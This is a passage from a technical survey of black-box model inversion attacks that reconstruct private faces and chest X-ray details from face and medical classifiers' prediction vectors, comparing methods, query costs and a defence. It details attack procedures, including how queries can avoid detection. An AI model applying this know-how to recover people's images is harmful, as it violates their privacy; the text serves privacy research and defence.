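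Step 1 arranges the prediction vector as an image, although its scores have no spatial order, so that the remaining steps can reuse an existing image encoder. *Feature-Style Encoder for Style-Based GAN Inversion* (Yao, Newson and colleagues, 2022) introduced that encoder to find W+ codes for real photographs. Liu and colleagues start from its trained weights, so the back half of their encoder can already turn a face into a code. The new layers in step 1 have to turn the scores into something enough like a face for the back half to use.

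The row of 8,640 numbers includes all four blocks because StyleGAN needs broad structure for its coarse layers and detail for its fine ones. A ResNet goes in the opposite order, with fine detail in its early blocks and broad structure in its late ones. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *E2Style* that an encoder which uses only its last features has to fit all these levels into those features. Their encoder predicts the first nine codes from its deepest features, the next five from the middle and the last four from the shallowest. In Yao and colleagues' encoder, each linear layer can draw on every block, so training determines how much it uses each one.

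The original image encoder has a second branch, which replaces one of the generator's internal grids to restore spatial detail that a W+ code loses. Liu and colleagues leave it out because they found that it lowered attack accuracy. The branch is better suited to encoding photographs, because a photograph contains the exact position of every feature and a prediction vector probably does not.

### What each loss compares

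The pixel loss is the plain distance between the two pictures:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mse} = \lVert G(E(p)) - x \rVert_2$$

It keeps colours and the general layout right. On its own it favours the blurred averages that Dosovitskiy and Brox described.

The perceptual loss, LPIPS, compares features from a pretrained image network $F$ instead of pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{lpips} = \lVert F(G(E(p))) - F(x) \rVert_2$$

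Moving a strand of hair by one pixel changes many pixel values but hardly changes these features, so the generator can produce sharp hair without a large penalty for slightly misplacing it.

The identity loss uses ArcFace, a network trained to recognise faces. It takes ArcFace's features $R_j$ at five depths and adds up how far the two faces are from pointing in the same direction at each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{id} = \sum_{j=1}^{5}\big(1 - \langle R_j(G(E(p))), R_j(x)\rangle\big)$$

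The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. Similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would give a loss of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5, and a perfect match at every level gives 0. Wei and colleagues introduced the five-level version for photograph editing because they wanted stronger guidance than an earlier encoder, which compared faces at only one level.

The parsing loss has the same form:

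$$\mathcal{L}_{parse} = \sum_{j=1}^{5}\big(1 - \langle P_j(G(E(p))), P_j(x)\rangle\big)$$

Here $P$ is a face-parsing network, which marks which parts of a picture are eyes, mouth, hair and so on. Wei and colleagues added this loss because recognition features describe the face as a whole and tend to miss local details such as glasses.

Liu and colleagues add a fifth loss of their own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{align\_reg} = \lVert f_E - x \rVert_2$$

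This loss compares the intermediate grid $f_E$, rather than the generated face, with the photograph that produced the prediction vector. It makes $f_E$ look more like that photograph, which is the kind of input the ResNet was previously trained on. The front of the encoder therefore does much the same job as the 2019 decoder of Yang and colleagues, which also enlarged a prediction vector into a picture. In Prediction-to-Image the picture can be rough, because the ResNet and StyleGAN still have to turn it into a face. Training minimises the sum of the five losses, with an adjustable weight on each except the pixel loss.

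All five losses can carry some information about identity, since a perfect copy of a photograph shows the same person. They differ in how they penalise an imperfect copy. The pixel loss and the regulariser weight a patch of background as heavily as an eye of the same size, and a change of lighting can increase them more than a different nose. The perceptual loss measures general visual likeness, so images of two people with the same hair, pose and background may score well on it. Parsing features describe the position and outline of the parts of a face, which narrows down who the person could be but doesn't identify them. Only the identity loss uses features that a network learned in order to tell people apart. In the tests of Liu and colleagues, removing it cut attack accuracy from 0.49 to 0.03, while removing any other single loss left accuracy at 0.42 or higher.

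This loss helps preserve the identity of the person in the public photograph, as the encoder never has a private face to compare with. The encoder learns to reconstruct public faces from the scores that the target model gives them, and the attack relies on the same mapping working for the private individuals that the model's labels represent.

### Choosing strangers who resemble the targets

An arbitrary set of public photographs is poor training data. Many of the faces resemble nobody in the private set, so the target model spreads its probability thinly over hundreds of people. Liu and colleagues suspect that these flat prediction vectors interfere with learning.

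They therefore send every public photograph to the target model first and keep, for each private person, the photographs with the highest probability for that person. Person 212's set might include a stranger with the same jaw, another with the same eyes and a third with similar hair. The attacker can use these photographs without knowing which feature raised the probability. In one setting, this selection raised attack accuracy from 0.34 to 0.59.

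Prediction-to-Image applies the same selection to faces generated by StyleGAN. The idea comes from Yao and colleagues, who noticed that codes from encoders trained only on real photographs give worse-looking pictures than StyleGAN's own codes. Generated faces come from codes that StyleGAN renders well, so training on them draws the encoder towards that part of the latent space.

The selection depends on finding a reasonable look-alike for everybody, which gets harder as the classifier covers more people. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) passed 20,000 generated faces through a classifier of 8,631 people. Of those people, 65.9% were not the top prediction for any face, and only 9% were the top prediction for five or more. Doubling the number of faces barely reduced the share of people with no faces, because the classifier assigned most of the new faces to the same common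 labels. Faces from a generator trained on more varied photographs were spread more evenly, but many people still had none.

Prediction-to-Image can still rank photographs for a person who is never the classifier's top answer. The classifier may then give the highest-ranked stranger a probability of 0.05 for that person and 0.80 for someone else, which is weak evidence of a likeness. The problem is smaller for the classifiers Liu and colleagues tested, which covered 50, 200 and 1,000 people.

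### Attacking with only a label

During the attack, the attacker wants a picture of person 212 but has no prediction vector from any photograph of that person. Using a one-hot vector for person 212, the obvious substitute, fails almost completely.

Liu and colleagues instead return to the public photographs that scored highest for person 212. They encode each photograph's prediction vector $p_i$ into a latent code $w_i$, and average the codes:

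$$w_{ens} = \frac{\sum_i \max(p_i)\, w_i}{\sum_i \max(p_i)}$$

The weight $\max(p_i)$ is the largest probability in each vector. Suppose codes had only two numbers, and two look-alikes gave the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), with top probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The weights add up to 1.5, so the weighted average is (0.6/1.5, 0.9/1.5) = (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to the code of the look-alike with the more confident prediction. The generator then draws one face from the averaged code.

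The formula assumes that the classifier's top answer for each photograph is the target. Suppose the target is person 212, and the classifier gives a stranger's photograph a probability of 0.05 for person 212 and 0.80 for person 7. The weight is then 0.80, so the stranger's likeness to person 7 counts heavily in the portrait of person 212. Weighting by the target's own probability would avoid this.

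Before encoding, the method also raises the target's score a little. It adds an amount $m$ to the probability $S_c$ of the target person $c$ and takes it from everyone else in proportion:

$$S_c' = S_c + m, \qquad S_k' = S_k - \frac{m\,S_k}{1 - S_c} \quad (k \neq c)$$

For example, if the vector is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), with the target first, and $m = 0.035$, the target rises to 0.635. The other two probabilities sum to 0.40, so the second falls by three quarters of the 0.035 and the third by one quarter. The new vector is (0.635, 0.274, 0.091), which still sums to 1.

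This adjustment keeps the ratios among the other people's probabilities. The second person is still three times as likely as the third, so the part of the vector that describes the face by its likeness to others does not change. Small increases in the target's probability raised attack accuracy, but larger ones, between 0.035 and 0.1, reduced it sharply. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the altered vectors no longer resembled real ones. The formula also fails when the target's probability is already 0.98, because adding 0.035 makes the other probabilities negative.

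### Why averaging codes works better than averaging predictions

Liu and colleagues compared three inputs, using target models of the Face.evoLVe design, a face-recognition network, and public photographs from FFHQ, a varied set of 70,000 faces. The private sets were 50 people from PubFig83, a collection of public figures, 200 from FaceScrub and 1,000 from CelebA. The entries are attack accuracy:

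| Input at attack time | PubFig83 | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot vector | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Average of the prediction vectors | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Average of the latent codes | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The one-hot results match chance. An attack that drew the same face for every label would be right for one person in 50 (0.02) or one in 200 (0.005). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the information lost in a one-hot vector. That cannot be the whole reason, because the smoothed labels tested by Jeong and colleagues contained only the person's identity and still supported a working attack, though with a different encoder and a search afterwards. A one-hot vector is also unlike anything in the training data, because once the software has replaced its zeros with a tiny value, the encoder receives hundreds of identical, extreme numbers.

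The other two rows use the same look-alikes and differ only in when the averaging happens. The order matters because the encoder is not linear, so the code of an average differs from the average of the codes. The first nonlinear step is the logarithm. Suppose one look-alike has a probability of 0.3 for person 7 and another has 0.0003. Their average is about 0.15, which represents a strong likeness to person 7. Averaging the logarithms instead corresponds to a probability of about 0.0095, a much weaker likeness. The larger value dominates an average of probabilities, so the result may be a combination of likenesses that no single face has.

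Averaging afterwards lets the encoder process each vector as it came from a real picture. Each look-alike's code can be written as

$$w_i = w_{id} + e_i$$

where $w_{id}$ is a code for the target's face and $e_i$ is whatever belongs only to the look-alike. The average keeps $w_{id}$ and averages the differences. If $n$ differences of similar size point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and what remains is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as large as one of them. Liu and colleagues describe their aim in this way, as moving the centre of the codes closer to the target's own code. Differences that the look-alikes share do not cancel. If all of them are smiling, so is the portrait, whatever the target usually looks like.

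On this account, the attack may only be blending look-alikes, with the prediction vectors used only to choose them. Liu and colleagues tested this by encoding the chosen photographs directly with Yao and colleagues' image encoder and averaging the codes. The resulting faces matched the targets less often than those from Prediction-to-Image, so the prediction vectors added something that the photographs alone did not. A plausible reason is that a code made from a photograph captures everything about the stranger, while a code made from the target model's prediction vector emphasises the features that the classifier uses.

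Single vectors gave poor results, even when Liu and colleagues took them from the target's own private photographs for comparison. This limits the method's use against the look-alike app, where an attacker has one posted vector and wants the photograph it came from. Most of the method's success comes from combining several vectors, which is better suited to producing a typical portrait of the target than to recovering a particular picture.

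### Results against other black-box attacks

The main comparison used three target models, each trained on 64 × 64 pixel images of 1,000 people from CelebA. The baselines were the 2019 decoder of Yang and colleagues and two methods that search a generator's latent space, MIRROR and RLB-MI. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes MIRROR as a genetic search that keeps and varies the codes that raise the target's probability, and RLB-MI as a series of moves chosen by a reinforcement-learning agent, which is trained with the classifier's confidence as the reward.

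The public photographs came either from other people in CelebA or from FFHQ, and the entries are again attack accuracy:

| Target model | Public photographs | 2019 decoder | MIRROR | RLB-MI | Prediction-to-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CelebA | 0.075 | 0.413 | 0.659 | 0.715 |
| ResNet-152 | CelebA | 0.041 | 0.570 | 0.804 | 0.865 |
| Face.evoLVe | CelebA | 0.111 | 0.530 | 0.793 | 0.830 |
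| VGG16 | FFHQ | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152 | FFHQ | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Face.evoLVe | FFHQ | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Prediction-to-Image came first among these attacks in every row. It beat the 2019 decoder by a very wide margin and RLB-MI by between 4 and 9 percentage points. The 8.5% improvement that Liu and colleagues report is relative, from 0.659 to 0.715. In a small comparison, 20 people also chose its faces over RLB-MI's about three times out of four.

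The choice of public photographs mattered more than the choice between the two best attacks. Against VGG16, Prediction-to-Image fell from 0.715 with CelebA photographs to 0.35 with FFHQ, and RLB-MI fell by a similar amount. Public and private pictures from the same collection share a photographic style, cropping and a population of celebrities. A real attacker would rarely have such a good match, so the FFHQ rows are the better guide to real attacks. The private faces were still recoverable with FFHQ, since PLG-MI, a white-box attack, fell only from 0.970 to 0.86 against the same model.

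It is less clear how far to trust the smaller gaps. Liu and colleagues repeated the FFHQ attack on a second Face.evoLVe model, which they trained themselves on CelebA. MIRROR scored 0.40 there, compared with 0.19 in the table, and overtook RLB-MI, which dropped from 0.41 to 0.33. Prediction-to-Image hardly changed, at 0.49. Since scores can differ by 10 or 20 points between two models of the same design, a 4-point lead is weak evidence by itself, though coming first every time is better evidence.

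Accuracy was higher for smaller private sets, at 0.82 for the 50 people from PubFig83 and 0.59 for the 200 from FaceScrub. Liu and colleagues attribute this to selection, since a public collection is more likely to contain a good look-alike for each of 50 people than for each of 1,000. With a smaller set, the evaluation classifier also has fewer possible wrong answers. The collections differ in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

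LOKT did better than Prediction-to-Image even though it uses only the target model's output labels. It collects many of these labels, trains copies of the target model on them, and then runs white-box attacks on the copies. Against VGG16 with CelebA photographs, it reached an accuracy of 0.873, which fell to 0.450 when Liu and colleagues limited its queries. Prediction-to-Image therefore has the advantage when queries are limited, but a black-box attacker who can make more queries can reach higher accuracy with LOKT.

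### What the queries cost

For an attack on 300 people, Liu and colleagues counted these queries to the target model:

| Attack | Queries |
|---|---|
| Prediction-to-Image | 0.13 million |
| MIRROR | 1.85 million |
| LOKT | 12.66 million |
| BREP-MI (the label-only search of Kahla and colleagues) | 17.98 million |
| RLB-MI | 36 million |

Prediction-to-Image needs queries only to score the public pictures. Each prediction vector contains a probability for every person, so the same 130,000 queries are enough for all 300 people and would be enough for 1,000. Li and colleagues put the price of commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per call. At $0.001, the 300 portraits cost about $130 with Prediction-to-Image and $36,000 with RLB-MI. If the service allowed 5,000 queries a day, Prediction-to-Image would take 26 days and RLB-MI almost 20 years.

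Prediction-to-Image needs fewer queries than RLB-MI when an attacker wants to reconstruct many people from the same classifier, but not for a single target. RLB-MI needs about 120,000 queries for one person, slightly fewer than the 130,000 that Prediction-to-Image uses before it reconstructs anyone. Li and colleagues count only 80,000 queries per person for RLB-MI, which would make the difference larger.

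Prediction-to-Image's queries may also be harder to notice. Li and colleagues observe that a search sends long runs of nearly identical faces, which a service could detect and block. Prediction-to-Image sends ordinary photographs of different people. It can send them in any order because no query depends on an earlier answer.

### Searches and trained inverters since 2024

Much of the later black-box work went back to searching but tried to use fewer queries. SMILE, the attack of Li and colleagues, sends 2,500 generated faces to the target model and uses the outputs to adapt a ready-made face recogniser into a rough local copy. A white-box attack on the copy, which needs no queries to the target, produces a first guess at the latent code. A gradient-free search then improves the guess with about 1,000 queries to the target model.

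SMILE therefore needs 2,500 queries plus 1,000 for each person, or 52,500 for 50 people. According to the SMILE paper, MIRROR needs 1.1 million for the same 50. Prediction-to-Image uses a fixed 130,000 queries, so SMILE needs fewer for up to about 127 targets and more beyond that, though the attacks in the two papers targeted different classifiers.

Li and colleagues also tested SMILE on harder targets, publicly available classifiers of between 2,622 and 10,575 people that used larger pictures. Against one trained on the VGGFace2 collection, SMILE with the better of two generators matched the right person 69% to 74% of the time, compared with 63% for RLB-MI and 45% for MIRROR. Li and colleagues noticed that some of RLB-MI's successes were badly distorted pictures that fooled the evaluation classifier. If this also happened in Liu and colleagues' tests, Prediction-to-Image's lead over RLB-MI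 is larger than the table shows. Like RLB-MI, *PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, but it trains the agent with a different algorithm. Neither Shou nor Li and colleagues ran Prediction-to-Image, so they provide no independent check of its results.

Work on trained inverters has continued on a smaller scale. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) trains a network to turn prediction vectors back into pictures, as Yang and colleagues did, but uses only AI-generated images, so the attacker doesn't need to collect public photographs. Prediction-to-Image only partly reduces that need, by mixing in generated faces. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* describes another attack, which extends trained inversion to services that return only labels. The attack estimates the missing probabilities from an image's distance from the boundary between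 two labels, then trains an inversion network on the estimates.

*DiffMI* (2025) attacks face templates by searching with a ready-made diffusion model, without any training. In the same comparison, a trained deconvolution network recovered slightly more faces, but training it took 6.4 million queries and a day and a half on two data-centre processors, and it works only for templates from ArcFace. Both attacks beat the GAN-based ones in that test. Prediction-to-Image needs about a fiftieth as many queries as the deconvolution network, probably because it starts with a pretrained generator and image encoder. Like that network, it is tied to one target model. Its first layer takes one score for each person in a particular classifier, so a new target model requires a new encoder.

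White-box search is still the usual way to measure how much a classifier leaks. Smith and colleagues used two such attacks, PPA and IF-GMI, in their 2026 experiments. PPA samples many StyleGAN codes, improves the promising ones and selects the best results. IF-GMI also adjusts the features inside the generator. White-box attacks require access to the whole model, so their results do not measure how well an encoder would do with only the classifier's outputs.

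A defence from 2025 is aimed at the outputs. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Shield Defense*, edit each prediction vector before the service returns it. Their method draws a label $y$ at random according to the model's own probabilities and looks up $q_y$, the average prediction vector for photographs with that label. It then replaces the vector $p$ with the vector $p'$ that solves

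$$\min_{p'} \; \mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, q_y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p' - p \rVert_1 \le \varepsilon H(p)$$

KL measures how much two probability vectors differ, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the original vector, which is high when the model is unsure. The method moves every answer towards the standard answer for its label, and moves uncertain answers furthest.

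This cut MIRROR's accuracy from 18.0% to 3.2% and LOKT's from 50.2% to 1.2% in attacks on a 152-layer CelebA classifier, with FFHQ as the public data. The classifier's own accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.1%. MIRROR's 18.0% without the defense is close to the 19% to 24% that Liu and colleagues reported with FFHQ, which suggests that their comparison did not unfairly understate MIRROR's performance.

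Zhuang and colleagues did not test Prediction-to-Image, but their defence removes the information that the attack's encoder learns from. Two strangers who both resemble person 212 would get nearly the same vector, and the encoder would have to map it to two different faces. The classifier is also likely to be least certain about the public look-alikes, so their vectors would change the most.

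## Encoders trained on latent codes: Targeted Model Inversion

Prediction-to-Image compares images during training because the correct latent code for a real photograph is unknown. Targeted Model Inversion (Jeong et al., 2024) avoids this problem by starting from a latent code. The attacker picks a code, generates a face from it with StyleGAN, and sends the face to the target model. The attacker therefore knows which code produced each prediction vector and can train an encoder to map the vector to the code itself.

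Unlike Prediction-to-Image, it is an instance-specific attack, which tries to recover the photograph behind one observed vector.

### Training pairs with known codes

For each training example, the attacker passes a random code through StyleGAN's own mapping network and records the resulting code $w$ in W. The rest of the generator, $g$, draws the face $x = g(w)$, and the target model $f$ returns its prediction vector $\hat{y} = f(x)$. Jeong and colleagues collected 100,000 such triples $(w, x, \hat{y})$. They then trained a new mapping network $m'$ to minimise the squared error

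$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert w - m'(\hat{y}) \rVert^2\big]$$

The new network replaces StyleGAN's original mapping network. It takes a prediction vector instead of random numbers and outputs a code of the same length, 512 numbers, so the rest of the generator can stay as it is. The attacker can download the generator and needs no further face photographs.

However, the encoder learns only from generated faces and must then work on vectors from real ones. Some photographs have no exact code in W, which is why Abdal and colleagues had to move to the larger space W+. Jeong and colleagues also shift each training code partway towards the average before generating the face. Karras and colleagues describe this technique and report that it improves average image quality but loses some variety. The encoder therefore trains on faces that are more ordinary than some it will have to reconstruct.

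### What squared error does with an ambiguous output

Suppose a latent code were a single number, and the codes +1 and −1 led to the same prediction vector equally often. The encoder has to give one answer, $a$, for that vector. Its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 - a)^2 = 1 + a^2$$

which is smallest at $a = 0$. Answering +1 would be exactly right half the time, but its average error would be 2 instead of 1. Training therefore pushes the encoder towards 0, a code that may never have produced this vector at all.

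StyleGAN has real counterparts to these codes. Karras and colleagues found that the centre of W gives an average-looking face, and that reflecting a code through the centre often reverses viewpoint, glasses, age, hair length and sex. If a classifier gave two such opposites the same vector, the encoder would output the average face, which resembles neither person. Most face classifiers would distinguish a young woman from an old man, but they may not distinguish a head turned left from its mirror image. The ImageNet reconstructions of Teterwak and colleagues suggest that logits often don't distinguish mirror images. The code halfway between the two head poses probably gives a face looking straight ahead.

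With many possible codes, the best answer is their average, weighted by how often each one occurs with that vector:

$$m'(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}[w \mid \hat{y}]$$

Dosovitskiy and Brox derived the same rule for pixels, where the average is blurred wherever the candidate images differ. Karras and colleagues, however, saw no artifacts as they moved codes in W towards the centre, so an averaged code is likely to give a clean, believable face. A viewer then can't tell which features came from the vector and which the encoder averaged.

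For identity, the effect is gradual. The average keeps a feature if all the codes that fit a vector have similar values along the corresponding direction in W, and moves it towards the middle if the values differ. All faces converge on the same one as their codes approach the centre, so an encoder that cannot determine the nose and jaw will produce more ordinary ones. Squared error also weights every number in the code equally, so an error that changes hair colour is penalised as much as an equally large error that turns the face into someone else. This training has no identity loss to correct for that.

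Glasses are closer to a yes-or-no feature. If +1 gives glasses, −1 gives none, and 30% of the generated faces with a certain vector wear them, the average is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ and the reconstruction will probably have no glasses. If 80% wear them, the average is 0.6 and the reconstruction will probably have glasses. The vector therefore doesn't have to determine whether the person wears glasses, as long as it shifts the odds far enough. In uncertain cases, the result depends on how common glasses are among StyleGAN's faces, regardless of whether the person in the photograph wore them.

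### Correcting the first code without more queries

The second half of the method refines the encoder's initial latent code with a gradient search. The target model provides no gradients, so Jeong and colleagues run the search on a surrogate, a local model that imitates the target.

Targeted Model Inversion builds the surrogate $f'$ from StyleGAN's discriminator, the network that learned to tell real faces from generated ones. It replaces the discriminator's last layer with one that has an output for each person, then trains the network to reproduce the target model's predictions on the same 100,000 faces, which requires no new queries. The surrogate also has to imitate any preprocessing the service applies before classification. In the experiments, the service cropped and resized each image in a way the attacker did not know.

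Starting from $w_0 = m'(\hat{y})$, the search repeats the step

$$w_{i+1} = w_i - \eta \, \nabla_w \lVert f'(g(w_i)) - \hat{y} \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It keeps the face whose surrogate prediction came closest to the observed vector. The target model takes no part, so its owner cannot notice the attack at this stage.

Refinement can undo some of the averaging. In the one-number example, let the classifier's output be $w^2$, so that +1 and −1 both give 1. The search then minimises $(w^2 - 1)^2$. If it starts at 0, it stays there because the slope is zero. From 0.1 it moves to +1, and from −0.1 to −1. Both answers fit the vector, and which one the search reaches depends on a small difference in the first code. Refinement can therefore replace an average face with a definite one, but it can't recover details that the vector doesn't determine.

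The search can also leave the region of natural faces and find a strange picture that happens to give the surrogate the right output. Jeong and colleagues use two safeguards. At intervals they reset a random part of the code to its value in $w_0$, which stops the search from committing too early to one style and can free it from a dead end. They then clip every number in the code to within one standard deviation of its mean:

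$$w^{(i)} \leftarrow \max\big(\min(w^{(i)},\, \mu^{(i)} + \sigma^{(i)}),\; \mu^{(i)} - \sigma^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $i$ indexes the entries of the code, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are computed from the training codes. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 1.8 becomes 1 and a value of 0.4 stays the same. If the values followed a bell curve, clipping would change about a third of the entries in an ordinary code, so it keeps faces natural partly by making them less unusual. Jeong and colleagues found that the attack scored about the same without clipping, although the faces often looked unnatural, so their scores evidently depend little on whether a face looks real.

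### Why the search needs a good starting code

The error surface of a face classifier has many local minima, so where a gradient search ends depends on where it starts. Other attacks start from a random latent code or from the sampled face with the highest probability for the target person. Jeong and colleagues argue that these starting points tend to be extreme and far from the photograph. A face can score highly for the target person even with the wrong pose, expression and glasses, and optimizing that score alone would not correct them.

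The encoder's first code uses the whole vector, and even before refinement it is closer to the photograph by feature distance than either alternative. A shorter search is less likely to end in the wrong local minimum or to exploit the surrogate's errors.

Li and colleagues provide separate evidence from their attack SMILE, which gets its starting codes without an encoder. They plotted search paths from two starting points: the sampled face with the highest confidence for the target, and a code already improved on a surrogate. The search from the improved code came near the target in very few steps and avoided a local optimum. These plots are illustrations, not a measured average.

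### Results on faces

In the main test, Jeong and colleagues attacked a ResNeSt-101 classifier of the 530 people in FaceScrub, using a StyleGAN2 generator that its developers had trained on FFHQ. They took 1,000 random photographs that were not in the classifier's training data, although other photographs of the same people were. They ran Targeted Model Inversion eight times and averaged the results. For most competing methods, they took the eight best candidates from the final output, which, if anything, should favour those methods.

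| Attack | Access | Attack accuracy | Feature distance (lower is closer) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Model Inversion | Black-box | 34.1% | 0.295 | 20.7% |
| 2019 decoder | Black-box | 4.4% | 0.386 | 0.3% |
| MIRROR | Black-box | 20.3% | 0.356 | 6.1% |
| RLB-MI | Black-box | 25.7% | 0.380 | 5.1% |
| BREP-MI | Label-only | 26.1% | 0.392 | 5.4% |
| PPA | White-box | 77.8% | 0.247 | 14.4% |
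| MIRROR | White-box | 81.3% | 0.249 | 12.6% |

Jeong and colleagues report two accuracies for Targeted Model Inversion, .3408 in the main comparison and .3804 in a later table that compares generators. The standard deviation in the main comparison is .0061, far too small to explain the gap. The other figures for the attack are identical in both places, so this looks like one result with two digits swapped. With either figure, the attack is more accurate than every black-box rival and far less accurate than the white-box attacks.

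White-box attacks score higher on accuracy because they optimize almost exactly what accuracy measures. They use the target model's own gradients to raise the probability of one person, and the evaluation classifier, trained on the same photographs, usually identifies the result as that person. Targeted Model Inversion tries to reproduce the whole output vector, even when it gives the right person a low probability. If the target model assigned the right person only 40% probability for a dim side view, a faithful reconstruction should also get about 40%, and the evaluation classifier may well identify it as someone else. The attack also has to work through an imperfect surrogate.

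The ranking reverses on coverage. Two photographs of the same actor, one smiling and one serious, have the same label, so a white-box search has the same target for both and nothing steers it toward a smile for only one. Targeted Model Inversion starts from a different vector for each photograph, which is why its coverage is 43.5% higher than PPA's in relative terms. The gap partly reflects a difference in purpose, since the rival methods aim for a typical face.

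The results for glasses show the same difference. PPA got them right 68.3% of the time, about as often as black-box MIRROR (69.8%) and much less often than Targeted Model Inversion (80.7%). Targeted Model Inversion's 11-point lead over MIRROR is easier to interpret than the scores themselves, because how good the scores are depends on how many of the original faces wore glasses. If half did, guessing would score 50%, but if very few did, an attack that never produced glasses could beat all three.

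Jeong and colleagues repeated the face test on two other classifier designs, DenseNet-169 and MobileNet-v3, and their attack again outperformed the competing black-box attacks on every measure. They also switched to a StyleGAN trained on painted portraits, but give only selected examples and no scores for this test. In those examples, the reconstructions look like paintings but keep facial features, pose and rough colours.

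### How many queries the attack saves

Targeted Model Inversion used 100,000 queries in total, regardless of how many vectors the attacker then inverted. Jeong and colleagues estimate that black-box MIRROR would need 5.4 million queries to reconstruct one face for each of the 530 people (100,000 for preparation plus 10,000 per person). The same method gives 1.16 million for BREP-MI.

MIRROR's query count varies between papers. Li and colleagues allow it 20,000 queries per person, which would make 10.7 million in total. Liu and colleagues counted a total for 300 people that works out at about 6,000 each, or roughly 3.2 million for 530. The saving is therefore between 30-fold and 100-fold.

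With only 5,000 queries, Targeted Model Inversion performed about as well as MIRROR did with no query limit. Under the commercial cap of 5,000 queries a day, the attacker could finish in one day, compared with 20 days for the full version. However, all the queries are generated faces, so a service that could recognise generated images might block them.

### Chest X-rays and cars

For X-rays, Jeong and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on the PadChest collection to recognise seven findings, such as pneumonia and emphysema. The generator was trained on a different collection, from the US National Institutes of Health. For cars, the target classifier recognised car models from the CompCars dataset, and the generator was trained on LSUN car photographs.

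| Task | Attack | Attack accuracy | Feature distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Targeted Model Inversion | 51.6% | 0.085 | 24.2% |
| X-rays | MIRROR, black-box | 77.9% | 0.109 | 1.7% |
| X-rays | PPA, white-box | 72.5% | 0.116 | 0.8% |
| X-rays | MIRROR, white-box | 86.3% | 0.114 | 1.4% |
| Cars | Targeted Model Inversion | 6.3% | 0.490 | 11.6% |
| Cars | MIRROR, black-box | 3.0% | 0.562 | 9.1% |
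| Cars | PPA, white-box | 6.7% | 0.559 | 5.0% |
| Cars | MIRROR, white-box | 5.3% | 0.558 | 3.4% |

Jeong and colleagues write that their method beat every competing black-box method on the reported measures, but black-box MIRROR leads by 26 points on X-ray accuracy. They are right that accuracy matters little here, since it only measures whether the reconstruction shows the right disease, which the attacker can read from the vector anyway. The private information is the patient's body, and the methods differ greatly in how well they cover it.

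The X-ray vector has only seven entries, and because they add up to 1, only six can vary freely. Even so, some reconstructions visibly matched the patient's sex and body shape, and the estimated age was wrong by 8.1 years on average, a smaller error than with any competing method. The competing methods produce a typical X-ray for each finding, so their results roughly indicate what the diagnosis alone reveals. The exact sizes of the seven probabilities probably provided the additional information about the patient.

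All the attacks did poorly at identifying the car model. Jeong and colleagues report that only their attack reproduced the original car's colour and orientation, although the target model did not have to recognise either.

### Testing the surrogate

Jeong and colleagues tested how much the surrogate limits the attack by replacing it with the real target model and keeping the encoder's starting code. This version needs the target's gradients, so it is a white-box attack. Performance improved by 63.7% on average, and the method now beat the competing white-box attacks on accuracy and feature distance as well as coverage.

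The first code was evidently good enough for a much better reconstruction, and the surrogate was limiting the attack. It is less clear how much the encoder contributed to beating the white-box rivals, because the search objective also differs. PPA and MIRROR raise one person's probability, while this method matches the full observed vector. A run with the real target model, the full vector and a random starting code would separate the two effects.

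In another test, they trained a surrogate from scratch on the same 100,000 faces. Its reconstructions kept some general features of the original face but lost the details, and often the person's identity. Those faces were apparently too few for a new network to learn both what distinguishes faces and how the target model scores them. The discriminator had already learned a good deal about faces while training against the generator.

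Li and colleagues had the same problem with far fewer examples. They adapted a ready-made face recogniser to imitate a classifier of 8,631 people, using 2,500 faces from a generator trained on CelebA. The copy correctly identified 5.0% of real test photographs when they retrained only its final classification layer, but 1.0% when they retrained all of it, because training on so few examples damaged the features it already had.

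### Few-query attacks of 2025

SMILE stands for Surrogate Model-based Inversion with Long-tailed Enhancement. The long tail consists of the many people whom the target model almost never predicts for a generated face. With only 2,500 faces from the CelebA generator, 88% of the 8,631 people were never the top prediction, and an ordinary surrogate learns very little about them.

Li and colleagues change the surrogate's training in several ways. They keep most of the face recogniser fixed, attach three classifiers that share the early layers, and average their predictions. One loss trains each classifier to match the target model's full prediction, with an extra term for the top label. Another pushes the classifiers' predictions away from their average, so that the three don't all learn the same common faces. Finally, a face gets up to about five times as much weight in training if its top label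 is rarely among the ten highest-scoring labels for faces in the sample.

With 2,500 faces from an FFHQ generator, these changes raised one surrogate's accuracy on real photographs from 12.1% to 36.5%. The surrogate is still a poor copy of the target model, but SMILE uses it only to find a starting code, and the final search on the real target model can correct the surrogate's errors. Targeted Model Inversion has no such stage, although its test with the real target model suggests that it would benefit from one.

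SMILE did particularly well against a SphereFace model trained on 10,575 people. With the CelebA generator, it reached 39% to 52% accuracy depending on the surrogate, compared with 16% for black-box MIRROR and zero for RLB-MI. White-box MIRROR reached 61%. Li and colleagues then tested the attacks on eight classifiers trained with defences against model inversion. SMILE reached 6% to 31% accuracy and was the best black-box attack on seven of them, but white-box PPA reached 35% to 94%. Defences that look strong against a black-box attack may therefore protect much less once the model leaks.

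Shou takes another approach in PPO-MI, named after proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. The agent starts at a random latent code $s_t$ and proposes another code $a_t$. The next position is a mixture of the two:

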